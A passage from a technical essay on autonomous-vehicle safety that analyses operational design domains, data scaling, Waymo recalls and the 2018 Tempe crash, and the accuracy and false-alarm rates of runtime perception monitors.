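2. Anything physically possible can happen on a road.
3. Every such separation is therefore wrong somewhere, and the car will sometimes meet things that its designers left out.
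4. Even for what they included, there are too many combinations to test, so some scenarios inside the ODD are unknown to the car.

Cyclists and pedestrians are not allowed on motorways, so designers of a motorway system may forget them. When pedestrians began to wear face masks during the pandemic, perception software might have needed retraining even though no written ODD condition had changed. Electric scooters also appeared without a change in any written ODD condition.

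Omitting an attribute can make a coverage figure wrong. Suppose the tests for the imaginary ODD cover all 1,056 pairs, and someone then notices that the list omits a thirteenth attribute with four values, such as what people wear on their faces. The number of pairs rises to 1,248. If all the faces in the tests were bare, the tests cover only 1,104 pairs, and coverage falls from 100% to 88%. The Good-Turing estimate has the same weakness. If the developers ignore faces in their sorting, they assign a masked pedestrian to a familiar kind, and the mask is not counted as new in the estimate.

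The open-world arguments show that no ODD description is complete, which ISO also accepts, but not that the omissions are dangerous. According to Step 3, every separation is wrong, yet leaving out an event that happens once in a trillion miles does no practical harm. Marko and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they ask for statistical methods to show that the car will, with high probability, stay inside its ODD and among scenarios it has been tested on. They also think engineers can identify the relevant conditions with high confidence in simple settings such as motorways. Human drivers face the same open world and mostly cope. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) gives a good, modest version of the argument, that developers can treat this risk but never eliminate it.

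### Whether more data closes the gap

The strongest reply to all these arguments is that an unfamiliar scene is not yet a failure. If M₀ is the probability that a scene is of a new kind, and q is the share of new scenes that the car mishandles, then

expected number of mishandled new scenes = number of scenes × M₀ × q

In the earlier example, 500,000 × 0.004 gives 2,000 new scenes. If the car handles 99% of them, it fails to handle 20, and some of those failures will do no harm. Better generalisation lowers q, while simulation and larger fleets can lower both M₀ and q by supplying more kinds of scene to learn from. Developers can estimate q for a known kind of scene, such as those with a wheelchair, by removing every example from the training data and then testing on them. Kinds that nobody has thought of may be harder.

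Experiments support part of this reply. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared two designs of planning software on five training sets, each about twice as large as the one before. One design outputs a single best path. The other uses diffusion, a technique that can represent several plausible paths. The single-path planner was slightly better with little data but showed diminishing returns. The diffusion planner kept improving at a steady rate and was well ahead on the largest set. A plateau may therefore reflect the model's design rather than a limit on what a model can learn from data.

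If every doubling of the data brings the same gain, each further gain takes twice as much additional data as the last. Suppose each doubling removes 10% of the remaining errors. Halving the errors then takes about 96 times as much data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) studied this relationship on real recordings, with training sets from 16 to 8,192 hours, so that developers could predict how much data a given improvement requires. Average performance in ordinary driving may also improve while performance in the rarest situations does not. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that learning from data scales worse when situations have a heavy-tailed distribution, as the company believes they do in driving. This is a theoretical argument from a developer with an interest in defending its own approach,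 but it is consistent with the rule of three, since a million extra ordinary miles add almost no information about an event that occurs once in a billion.

Developers can avoid part of this cost by choosing which scenarios to add. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites 2024 work by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

Generated data can supply some rare scenarios. *OpenLongTail* (2026) converts ordinary single-camera videos into the synchronised views that a car's several cameras would have recorded. Planners trained on these views handled rare events better in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions change what happens next. The benefit depended on whether the added videos resembled those rare events, and simply adding more videos was not an efficient way to improve the planners.

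Adding generated scenes without selecting them can make a planner drive worse. *PAD* (2026), which selects training data by their value to a particular planner, shows scenes in which a planner trained on real data plus the full pool of synthetic data drove worse than one trained on real data alone. With selected data, three different planners all improved. In one scene, their scores on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 0 to 98.9, from 77.8 to 100 and from 94.5 to 99.7. These are individual scenes chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how often such effects occur.

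Simulation also speeds up testing. O'Kelly et al. (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, directed a simulator towards dangerous situations and corrected the result for how rarely these occur. In a motorway scenario, they estimated the probability of an accident 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation. But the estimate holds only for the simulator's model of traffic. If the model contains no one holding a stop sign on a pole, the faster search will not find failures involving such a person.

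Large fleets are the only remedy that needs no such model, because their cars encounter whatever is on the streets. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months instead of 12.5 years. In Koopman's second world, the same 3,000 cars would still need about 105 years to halve the rate of surprises.

A growing fleet also encounters more scenes. Suppose the extra data lower the share of new kinds from 0.4% to 0.1% of scenes, while the number of trips rises from 500,000 to 5 million. The fleet then meets 5,000 new scenes instead of 2,000, so q would have to fall by 60% to keep the number of mishandled scenes the same. Koopman sees this effect in the recent run of robotaxi recalls and news reports, as more cars drive more miles in more cities.

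## Cases in which robotaxis failed inside their approved domain

Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. Two concerned freeway lanes closed to traffic, and one each concerned school buses, flooded roads and police officers directing traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) notes that, by Waymo's own figures, its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Recalls and regulators' orders record failures that someone noticed and thought serious, so they can't show how common such failures are.

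In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that a product has a safety defect, with a plan to remedy it. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update, and the cars often stay in service. The manufacturer writes the report and NHTSA publishes it. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 25E084 (2025) on school buses, 26E026 (2026) on flooded roads and 26E035 (2026) on freeway construction zones. Elsewhere in these reports, Waymo describes what the software did but never mentions training data.

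A failure inside the domain may come from missing data, failed learning, a poor response to reported uncertainty, or a planning error, in which the system detects the situation correctly but chooses the wrong action. A reader can often tell from the reports whether the system detected something, but telling whether a missed detection came from missing data or failed learning requires access to the company's training set.

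Waymo's published operational design domain (ODD) applies only in California, where the state approved it in November 2025. For events in Arizona or Texas, it is clear only that Waymo was letting its cars drive on those roads at the time.

| Case | Place and date | Most likely problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian pushing a bicycle | Tempe, Arizona, March 2018 | Unstable classification, then a delayed response |
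| Stopped school buses | Austin, Texas, and possibly elsewhere, from September 2025 | Wrong choice after correct detection |
| Dark traffic lights | San Francisco, December 2025 | Reported doubt |
| Flooded road | San Antonio, Texas, April 2026 | Wrong choice after correct detection |
| Officer directing traffic | May 2026 | Wrong choice once the officer was hidden |
| Closed freeway lanes | Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, April to November 2026 | Failed detection in Phoenix, and failed detection, a wrong choice or both in California |

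### The Tempe crash of 2018

The oldest case involved a test car, not a commercial robotaxi. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS) killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An operator was at the wheel to supervise. The road was dry and had street lighting, and Uber had mapped the test route.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the impact in its 2019 report. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, so it was then roughly 110 metres away, several times the distance it needed to stop. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software stopped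 using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was crossing.

The software identified a bicycle in the car's path and an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking to prevent reactions to false alarms, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before impact.

The changing labels suggest that the network had not learned to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, but the NTSB's findings do not establish whether such people were missing from its training data. The changing labels were also a sign of uncertainty, and the software had no suitable response to it. Uber's software also had design faults. It did not consider that pedestrians might cross away from a marked crossing, and the delay used up most of the remaining time.

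Ryan and McDermid cite this crash as evidence that learned models do not match a human description of the domain. This mismatch is part of the explanation, but a system with the same unstable labels could have braked earlier if it had tracked an object moving into its path. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

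### School buses

Waymo's cars stopped for American school buses and then drove on too early. These buses have flashing red lights and an arm with a stop sign that swings out while children get on or off. Drivers have to wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in.

Waymo traced this to a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The company told NHTSA that the feature had existed for some time, but that the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. A car waiting for a school bus could now calculate that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move off to get out of the way.

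In the first known event, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed a school bus whose stop arm was still out. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. On 2 December, after comparing the problem with how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, it decided to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles.

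The cars detected the bus and its signals well enough to stop or begin stopping, but then made the wrong choice. The new prediction method may include a learned model that misjudged what the bus was about to do, so there could also have been an earlier learning failure. But Waymo's remedy changed the cars' priorities, so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus.

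The August release shrank the software's competence region, and Waymo's tests before the release did not prevent this. An ODD check could not have detected the change, because the driving conditions, including the streets and the buses, stayed the same.

The fix does not seem to have fully solved the problem. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 violations, at least five of them after the fix. Some of those later violations may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. NHTSA, which was already investigating, told Waymo in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), that it would look for similar incidents.

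In November 2026 the agency opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a completed recall worked, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the school bus violations that prompted it happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Either the remedy was incomplete or the cars also pass school buses for some other reason, so the explanation in the 2025 recall may apply to only some of the violations.

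### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a report on the later freeway ban, describes the robotaxis as "shutting down". Waymo's more specific account, published a few days after the power cut, describes cars that stopped to ask for help.

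Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to the company, a car may occasionally send a remote worker a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Its cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requested confirmation that a backlog built up. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

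The cars were inside the ODD that California had approved a month earlier. Nothing in it requires working traffic lights.

This is the clearest example here of a system reporting doubt. The system identified the traffic lights as dark and had a rule for them, but still sometimes asked for confirmation. On an ordinary day, scattered broken lights produce a few such requests. The power cut affected a large part of the city, so cars in many places sent requests at the same time. Staffing for the average number of requests would not have been enough, because the requests shared one cause.

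Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The cars should then send fewer requests to remote workers, but this also removes a human check at some junctions. The importance of that check depends on how often remote workers had corrected a car's choice, which Waymo did not disclose.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo wrote in its recall report to NHTSA that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The report does not name the city, but Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* places the event in San Antonio and adds that the flood swept the car away.

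Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles, including those with the fifth and sixth generations of its automated driving system. According to Waymo, the vehicles may slow but not stop for a lane that may be impassable on roads with higher speed limits.

The car detected the water correctly but responded wrongly, which makes this a planning error. The word "potentially" also suggests some doubt. Detecting water may be easier for a car than determining its depth. Driving more slowly makes sense if the main danger is losing grip in shallow water, but gives little protection if the water is deep enough to carry the car away.

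The calculation of expected loss by Bickford Smith and colleagues shows why even a small chance of deep water should have been enough to stop the car. Suppose the chance that the water is impassable is only 5%, an unnecessary stop costs 1 and losing the car costs 1,000. Driving on has an expected loss of

0.05 × 1,000 = 50

while stopping has an expected loss of

0.95 × 1 = 0.95

These numbers are invented, and stopping on a fast road is also risky. But stopping would still be the better choice even if an unnecessary stop were 50 times as bad.

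On the day of the event, Waymo narrowed its approved scope of operation, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude "additional operating conditions" with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The word "additional" implies that the company had already excluded some conditions. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing that remedy.

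The interim remedy kept cars away from places likely to flood, so it depended on predicting where the water would be. It did not change what a car would do if it encountered deep water. The remedy seems to have been insufficient, as CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets.

### The officer hidden from view

Another recall, 26E087, followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a news site's summary of Waymo's filing, describes the crash. The Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

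The car had recognised the officer and the signal, but it drove on once the officer was out of view, although nobody had told it to go. If this account is accurate, the system obtained the information it needed and then stopped using it, as Uber's software did in Tempe when it discarded an object's past positions.

Testers could learn little about such an error from single images. An image of the junction just before the crash shows no officer and apparently no traffic, and a car with no other information could reasonably drive on. Testers would need a sequence in which someone gives a signal and then disappears behind a lorry. An ODD category such as "officer present" does not describe this sequence because it leaves out the order of events.

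Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November, along with another about closed freeway lanes.

### Freeway construction zones in April and May 2026

The freeway case is the longest, and it continued after Waymo applied a remedy. The dates up to June in the table below come from Waymo's report to NHTSA. For the autumn, Rivers summarises the filing for recall 26E086, and The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives the dates from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

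| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 April | A car drives past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more such entries occur in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
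| 8 June | Waymo decides on recall 26E035 |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway driving begins to return on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents occur in closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway |
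| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents occur |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086 |

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the signs that closed the ramps. Either missing data or failed learning could explain these detection failures. Because the roadworks were "pre-planned", better information from the road authorities could have kept the cars off those ramps even if the network still could not read the signs. Waymo first took this approach, making operational changes to improve awareness of freeway closures.

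Despite the changes, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane a month later, on 18 May, and continued among active roadworks. According to Waymo, the ADS gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error, while the second could again be due to missing data or failed learning. Different cars may have failed for different reasons.

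Passenger Elliot Slade said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that his car sped up in May after reaching a confusing merge with construction signs, lights and police ahead. Police chased it before it left the freeway for a residential area. His account does not establish whether this was one of the seven cars or why it accelerated.

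In California, a freeway with roadworks was inside Waymo's written ODD, which includes freeways and does not exclude construction. The approved scope may have been narrower. If Waymo was routing its cars around the closures it knew about, it did not intend them to drive in those zones. A car that failed to recognise a closure would then also fail to notice that it had left the approved scope.

Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 vehicles. The updated software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one. This slowdown depends on the software reporting uncertainty, so it can't help if the software misses every sign of the zone. Because the remedy addressed several possible causes, it doesn't show which of them led to the failure on 18 May.

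Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks and allow more remote assistance. It began returning cars to freeways four days before the whole fleet had the new software, although it may have sent only cars that already had it.

### The return of the problem and California's ban

Rivers reports eight further incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

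The DMV gives 5 November as the date for all three cars near Burlingame, while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that they entered on separate occasions. The dates fit best if these cars are among the first eight incidents and the three incidents of 9 November are additional. The DMV imposed its ban on 11 November but announced it on 17 November.

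On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past a police car that was running what Californians call a traffic break and, according to Rivers, drove briefly onto the shoulder. In a traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to let workers clear something from the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first one confused him and that he stayed behind the police.

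A traffic break is a good example of Koopman's rare combinations of common things. It consists of a police car and a freeway, both familiar, and drivers can tell that they should hold back only from the way the police car moves. The robotaxi may have lacked training examples of the manoeuvre, or it may have detected the police car correctly and treated it as a slow obstacle to overtake. Public information does not show which explanation is correct. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles when a robotaxi detects that it may be in a construction zone. That improvement may not have applied on an open freeway with no roadworks in sight.

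The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. According to CBS News, the department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. Waymo may still test on freeways with a trained person at the wheel, and its driverless cars continue to operate on city streets.

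The California DMV had approved freeways as part of Waymo's domain, then barred its cars from them because of how they performed there. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country. Until then, it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Recall 26E086 came two days after the ban was announced and covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet.

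### What the repeated entries imply

At least 13 entries occurred before the June remedy, all on just three days. Five cars in Phoenix failed on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. These were probably not independent failures, because cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas one human driver's mistake does not usually cause others to repeat it.

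The repetition also matters for Koopman's heavy-tail argument, in which nearly every surprise is new. Waymo had identified closed freeway lanes as a problem by the end of April but had difficulty fixing it, and the lanes kept causing incidents. Koopman's calculation assumes that every fix works and causes no new fault, so it is too optimistic for cases like this one.

The June remedy may have helped even though incidents continued. There were 11 in about six weeks of autumn, compared with 13 in about five weeks of spring, but a proper comparison requires the number of construction zones the cars passed in each period, which Waymo has not published. If the cars met three times as many closures in the autumn, for example, the rate per closure would have fallen by more than 70%. Some of the autumn incidents may also have had a new cause.

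At the end of November, Rivers reported that Waymo still had no final remedy for closed freeway lanes. In the meantime, the company was keeping its driverless cars off all freeways.

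## Detecting uncertainty while driving, and responding to it

Waymo took its cars off the freeways only after they had driven into closed lanes. A runtime monitor could in principle act earlier, because it checks during driving whether the car can still rely on its inputs, conditions or outputs. Some monitors check whether the car is still within its ODD. Others examine the camera image or the neural network itself, so they can raise an alarm even when every ODD condition is met.

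### What monitors check

Dario and colleagues sort monitors into three categories. ODD monitors check the operating conditions, out-of-distribution monitors check the input, and "out-of-model-scope" monitors check for signs that the model has failed. The third category includes estimates of the model's uncertainty and direct predictions of error. Distinguishing the last two is useful because a network can be certain and wrong.

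The table shows all four checks for a car driving towards low sun on a wet city street while its network places a lane line half a metre too far left.

| What the monitor checks | How | Result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ODD conditions | Compares rain, light, speed and position with the limits in the ODD | No alarm, because the ODD allows rain and low sun |
| Likeness to the training data | Compares brightness and other properties of the image with the training images | Alarm if few training images were this bright |
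| The model's uncertainty | Uses the network's scores, the disagreement within an ensemble or the known effect of glare | Alarm if the resulting estimate is high |
| Likely error | Looks for patterns that accompany wrong outputs | Alarm if, for example, the line jumps sideways between frames |

Many methods that their inventors call out-of-distribution detectors use the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues classify these methods as out-of-model-scope monitors, because an unusual internal value may occur when an image is unfamiliar or when the network processes a familiar one incorrectly.

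### How the scores come about

Most ODD monitors apply fixed rules, such as a limit on rainfall, and answer yes or no. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose a graded score for a car that parks itself:

1. Engineers name a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian.
2. They trace it back through a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could cause it, to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, lighting and speed.
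3. They turn the tree into a Bayesian network. Each event becomes a variable, with a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. Experts supply the first numbers, and data can refine them.
4. They add variables for how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how adequate the tests were and how uncertain the model is. To estimate model uncertainty, they run the detector repeatedly with some of its units randomly switched off and measure how much the outputs vary.
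5. During driving, sensors supply the current conditions e, and the software calculates the probability of q, that the detector is working properly:

P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e)

Suppose the sensors report rain but cannot measure the light, and 30% of rainy trips happen in the dark. According to the tables, the detector has a 95% chance of working properly in rainy daylight and an 80% chance in rainy darkness. The score is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.905. If a light sensor reports darkness, the score drops to 0.80, although the car is still inside its ODD.

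This method uses the terms that define the ODD for more than checking whether the vehicle is inside it. Its weakness is that the score depends on the experts' tables and is unaffected by any condition that has no variable. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built the software as a proof of concept.

Dario and colleagues measured how similar runway images were to the training data using four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy (here, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edge detail. They fitted a curve to the distribution of each number across the training images and rejected any new image with at least one extreme value. Such a monitor can detect fog or a blurred lens, but not that a person is holding a stop sign, because it does not interpret what the image shows.

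An uncertainty wrapper estimates a model's uncertainty without access to the model's internal values. It follows the division of uncertainty into model fit, data quality and scope compliance that Kläs helped develop. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, built one for a network that reads German traffic signs. They added nine simulated problems to the images, including rain, darkness, dirt on the lens and motion blur. A decision tree then sorted the images into groups, called leaves, with similar error rates, based on the severity of these problems. Each leaf had to contain at least 200 images from a separate calibration set. For a new image, the wrapper finds the matching leaf and returns an upper bound on that leaf's error rate, at 99.9% confidence.

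If a leaf holds 200 independent images and the network reads all of them correctly, the upper bound on its error rate is 3.4% at 99.9% confidence. This follows from the reasoning behind the rule of three, because a network with a 3.4% error rate would read all 200 correctly with a probability of (1 − 0.034)²⁰⁰, or about 0.001. The images are not fully independent, however, because the calibration set came from 392 recorded approaches to signs, each copied 28 times with different simulated conditions. Errors on copies of the same approach probably occur together, so the true confidence may be lower than 99.9%.

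*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains that a complete wrapper also estimates the chance that the model is outside its intended scope, for example from the car's GPS position, and combines this with the estimated chance of error inside the scope. A cautious way is to count every output outside the scope as an error. With a 1% chance of being outside the scope and a 3.4% error bound inside it, the combined estimate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.966, or about 4.4%.

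*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) criticises ensembles and other methods for the amount of computation they require and their lack of statistical guarantees. It favours conformal prediction, which uses calibration data to choose a margin around each output so that the margin contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The standard guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, so it can fail when the mix of conditions changes inside the ODD.

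For the error monitor in the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the network's last layer before the output for every correct detection in training. They grouped similar sets of values and, for each group, stored the lowest and highest value in each position, which defines a many-dimensional box. The monitor rejects a new detection if its values lie outside all the boxes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a stricter version for aircraft. It first identifies the internal features that the network needs for a sound answer, then discards any output for which those features are absent, however confident the network is.

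### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A detector may be excellent at recognizing unfamiliar inputs and still miss many of a network's errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by simulating a perfect detector. They used three collections of small photographs as familiar images and paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. Three sets showed new kinds of object, three had altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained deliberate attacks. Testing each pairing with two networks made 54 experiments. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could reject exactly those and count the network's remaining errors.

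When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments. It missed more with altered images and attacks. It also rejected correct outputs. For example, doubling the brightness of images lowered one network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard about four correct outputs for each error. Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking changed when they were tested on catching errors rather than unfamiliar images.

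Unfamiliar images are probably much rarer on the road than in these experiments, which makes the problem worse. Let r be the share of unfamiliar inputs, and let e_u and e_f be the network's error rates on unfamiliar and familiar inputs. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catches this share of all errors:

r × e_u / [r × e_u + (1 − r) × e_f]

Suppose a network is wrong on 50% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and a detector flags all the unfamiliar inputs and none of the familiar ones. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, the detector catches 91% of the errors. If 1% are unfamiliar, it catches only 9%, because most of the errors occur on familiar inputs.

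In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues measured real monitors by the errors they caught. The percentages below follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Share of errors rejected | Share of correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Likeness to the training data | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
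| Box monitor for errors | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The likeness monitor and the ODD check did little better than rejecting images at random, which would remove equal shares of errors and correct outputs. The box monitor was more selective. Together, the three rejected almost half of the errors, but they rejected so many correct outputs that the error rate among the accepted images fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

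The likeness monitor was much more useful when the researchers damaged the images. With the weakest of three levels of random noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of images, and the monitor rejected all of these errors but also almost every correct output. On images with medium frosted blur, it caught only about 16% of the errors.

### Errors that monitors find in driving perception

Studies of driving systems often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen error a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct output. A monitor that assigns scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every error above every correct output has an AUROC of 1.

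*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested monitors on LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans the car's path. A lane map counted as a failure if its matched lanes were off by more than 0.5 metres on average. A plan counted as a failure if it was more than 2 metres on average from the human driver's path.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored CenterPoint, a lidar detector, for frames in which it missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. CenterPoint did so in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or 15%. Their monitor summarises the detector's internal values with averages, spreads and extremes, then passes a short sequence of these summaries to a small network trained to recognise misses.

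| Task | Information the monitor uses | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong lane map | How unusual the internal values are | 0.636 to 0.729 |
| Wrong lane map | Internal values, after training on known errors | 0.780 |
| Wrong lane map | The lane map itself, after training on known errors | 0.825 |
| Plan far from the human path | Internal values, after training on known errors | 0.868 |
| Plan far from the human path | The plan, the driving command and the car's motion | 0.924 |
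| Missed road user | The detector's highest confidence score | 0.436 |
| Missed road user | Internal values from one frame | 0.686 |
| Missed road user | Internal values from four frames | 0.704 |

The lane-map results, which come from driving data, support Guérin and colleagues because monitors trained on known errors did better than those that measured only how unusual the network's internal values were. Adding internal values to monitors that used the network's outputs brought no statistically clear improvement, so an operator could build a comparable monitor for a network it bought without access to those values.

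The value of 0.924 is less impressive than it looks because failure here means distance from one recorded human path, and a plan can differ from that path and still be safe. A fast car also covers more metres in the same time, so speed alone may predict part of this error. Advani and colleagues checked other kinds of failure, including road-boundary contact and closeness to other road users, and again found no clear benefit from internal values.

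The results for missed road users are more worrying. The detector's own confidence predicted misses worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes produce both more misses and more chances of one very high score. When the four-frame monitor was set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also flagged 76% of the good frames. Only about 18% of its alarms would then be correct, compared with 15% if it flagged frames at random. At a less demanding setting, it caught half of the frames with a miss and flagged 24% of the good ones.

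Some monitors predict collisions instead of perception errors. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested one on Baidu's Apollo software in simulation. With false alarms in 5% of safe frames, it detected up to 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than existing monitors did, and its median warning time was 2.8 to 4.2 seconds. A second component searches for situations the monitor gets wrong and uses them to retrain it.

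At 50 km/h, a car travels 39 metres in 2.8 seconds. That is enough for a gentle stop, which takes about 32 metres at a deceleration of 3 m/s². At 100 km/h, it travels 78 metres in the same time, but the same gentle stop takes 129 metres, so the car would have to brake much harder.

### When doubtful scenes are rare

The test sets above contain many errors. Suppose instead that only one scene in 10,000 is doubtful, meaning that the car should not rely on its normal output there. A monitor catches 95% of the doubtful scenes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over a million scenes, the counts are:

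| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubtful scenes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other scenes | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, or 0.94%. In general, if r is the share of doubtful scenes, t the share of them that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate,

P(doubtful | alarm) = t × r / [t × r + f × (1 − r)]

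Most alarms are false because ordinary scenes outnumber doubtful ones by 9,999 to 1. Catching every doubtful scene would raise the share of true alarms only to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 ordinary scenes.

The alarm is still informative. It raises the chance that a scene is doubtful from 0.01% to 0.94%. Without an alarm, the chance falls to about 0.0005%. But if the car evaluates one scene per second, it gets about 36 false alarms an hour, too many for it to respond drastically to each one.

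### Evidence over several frames

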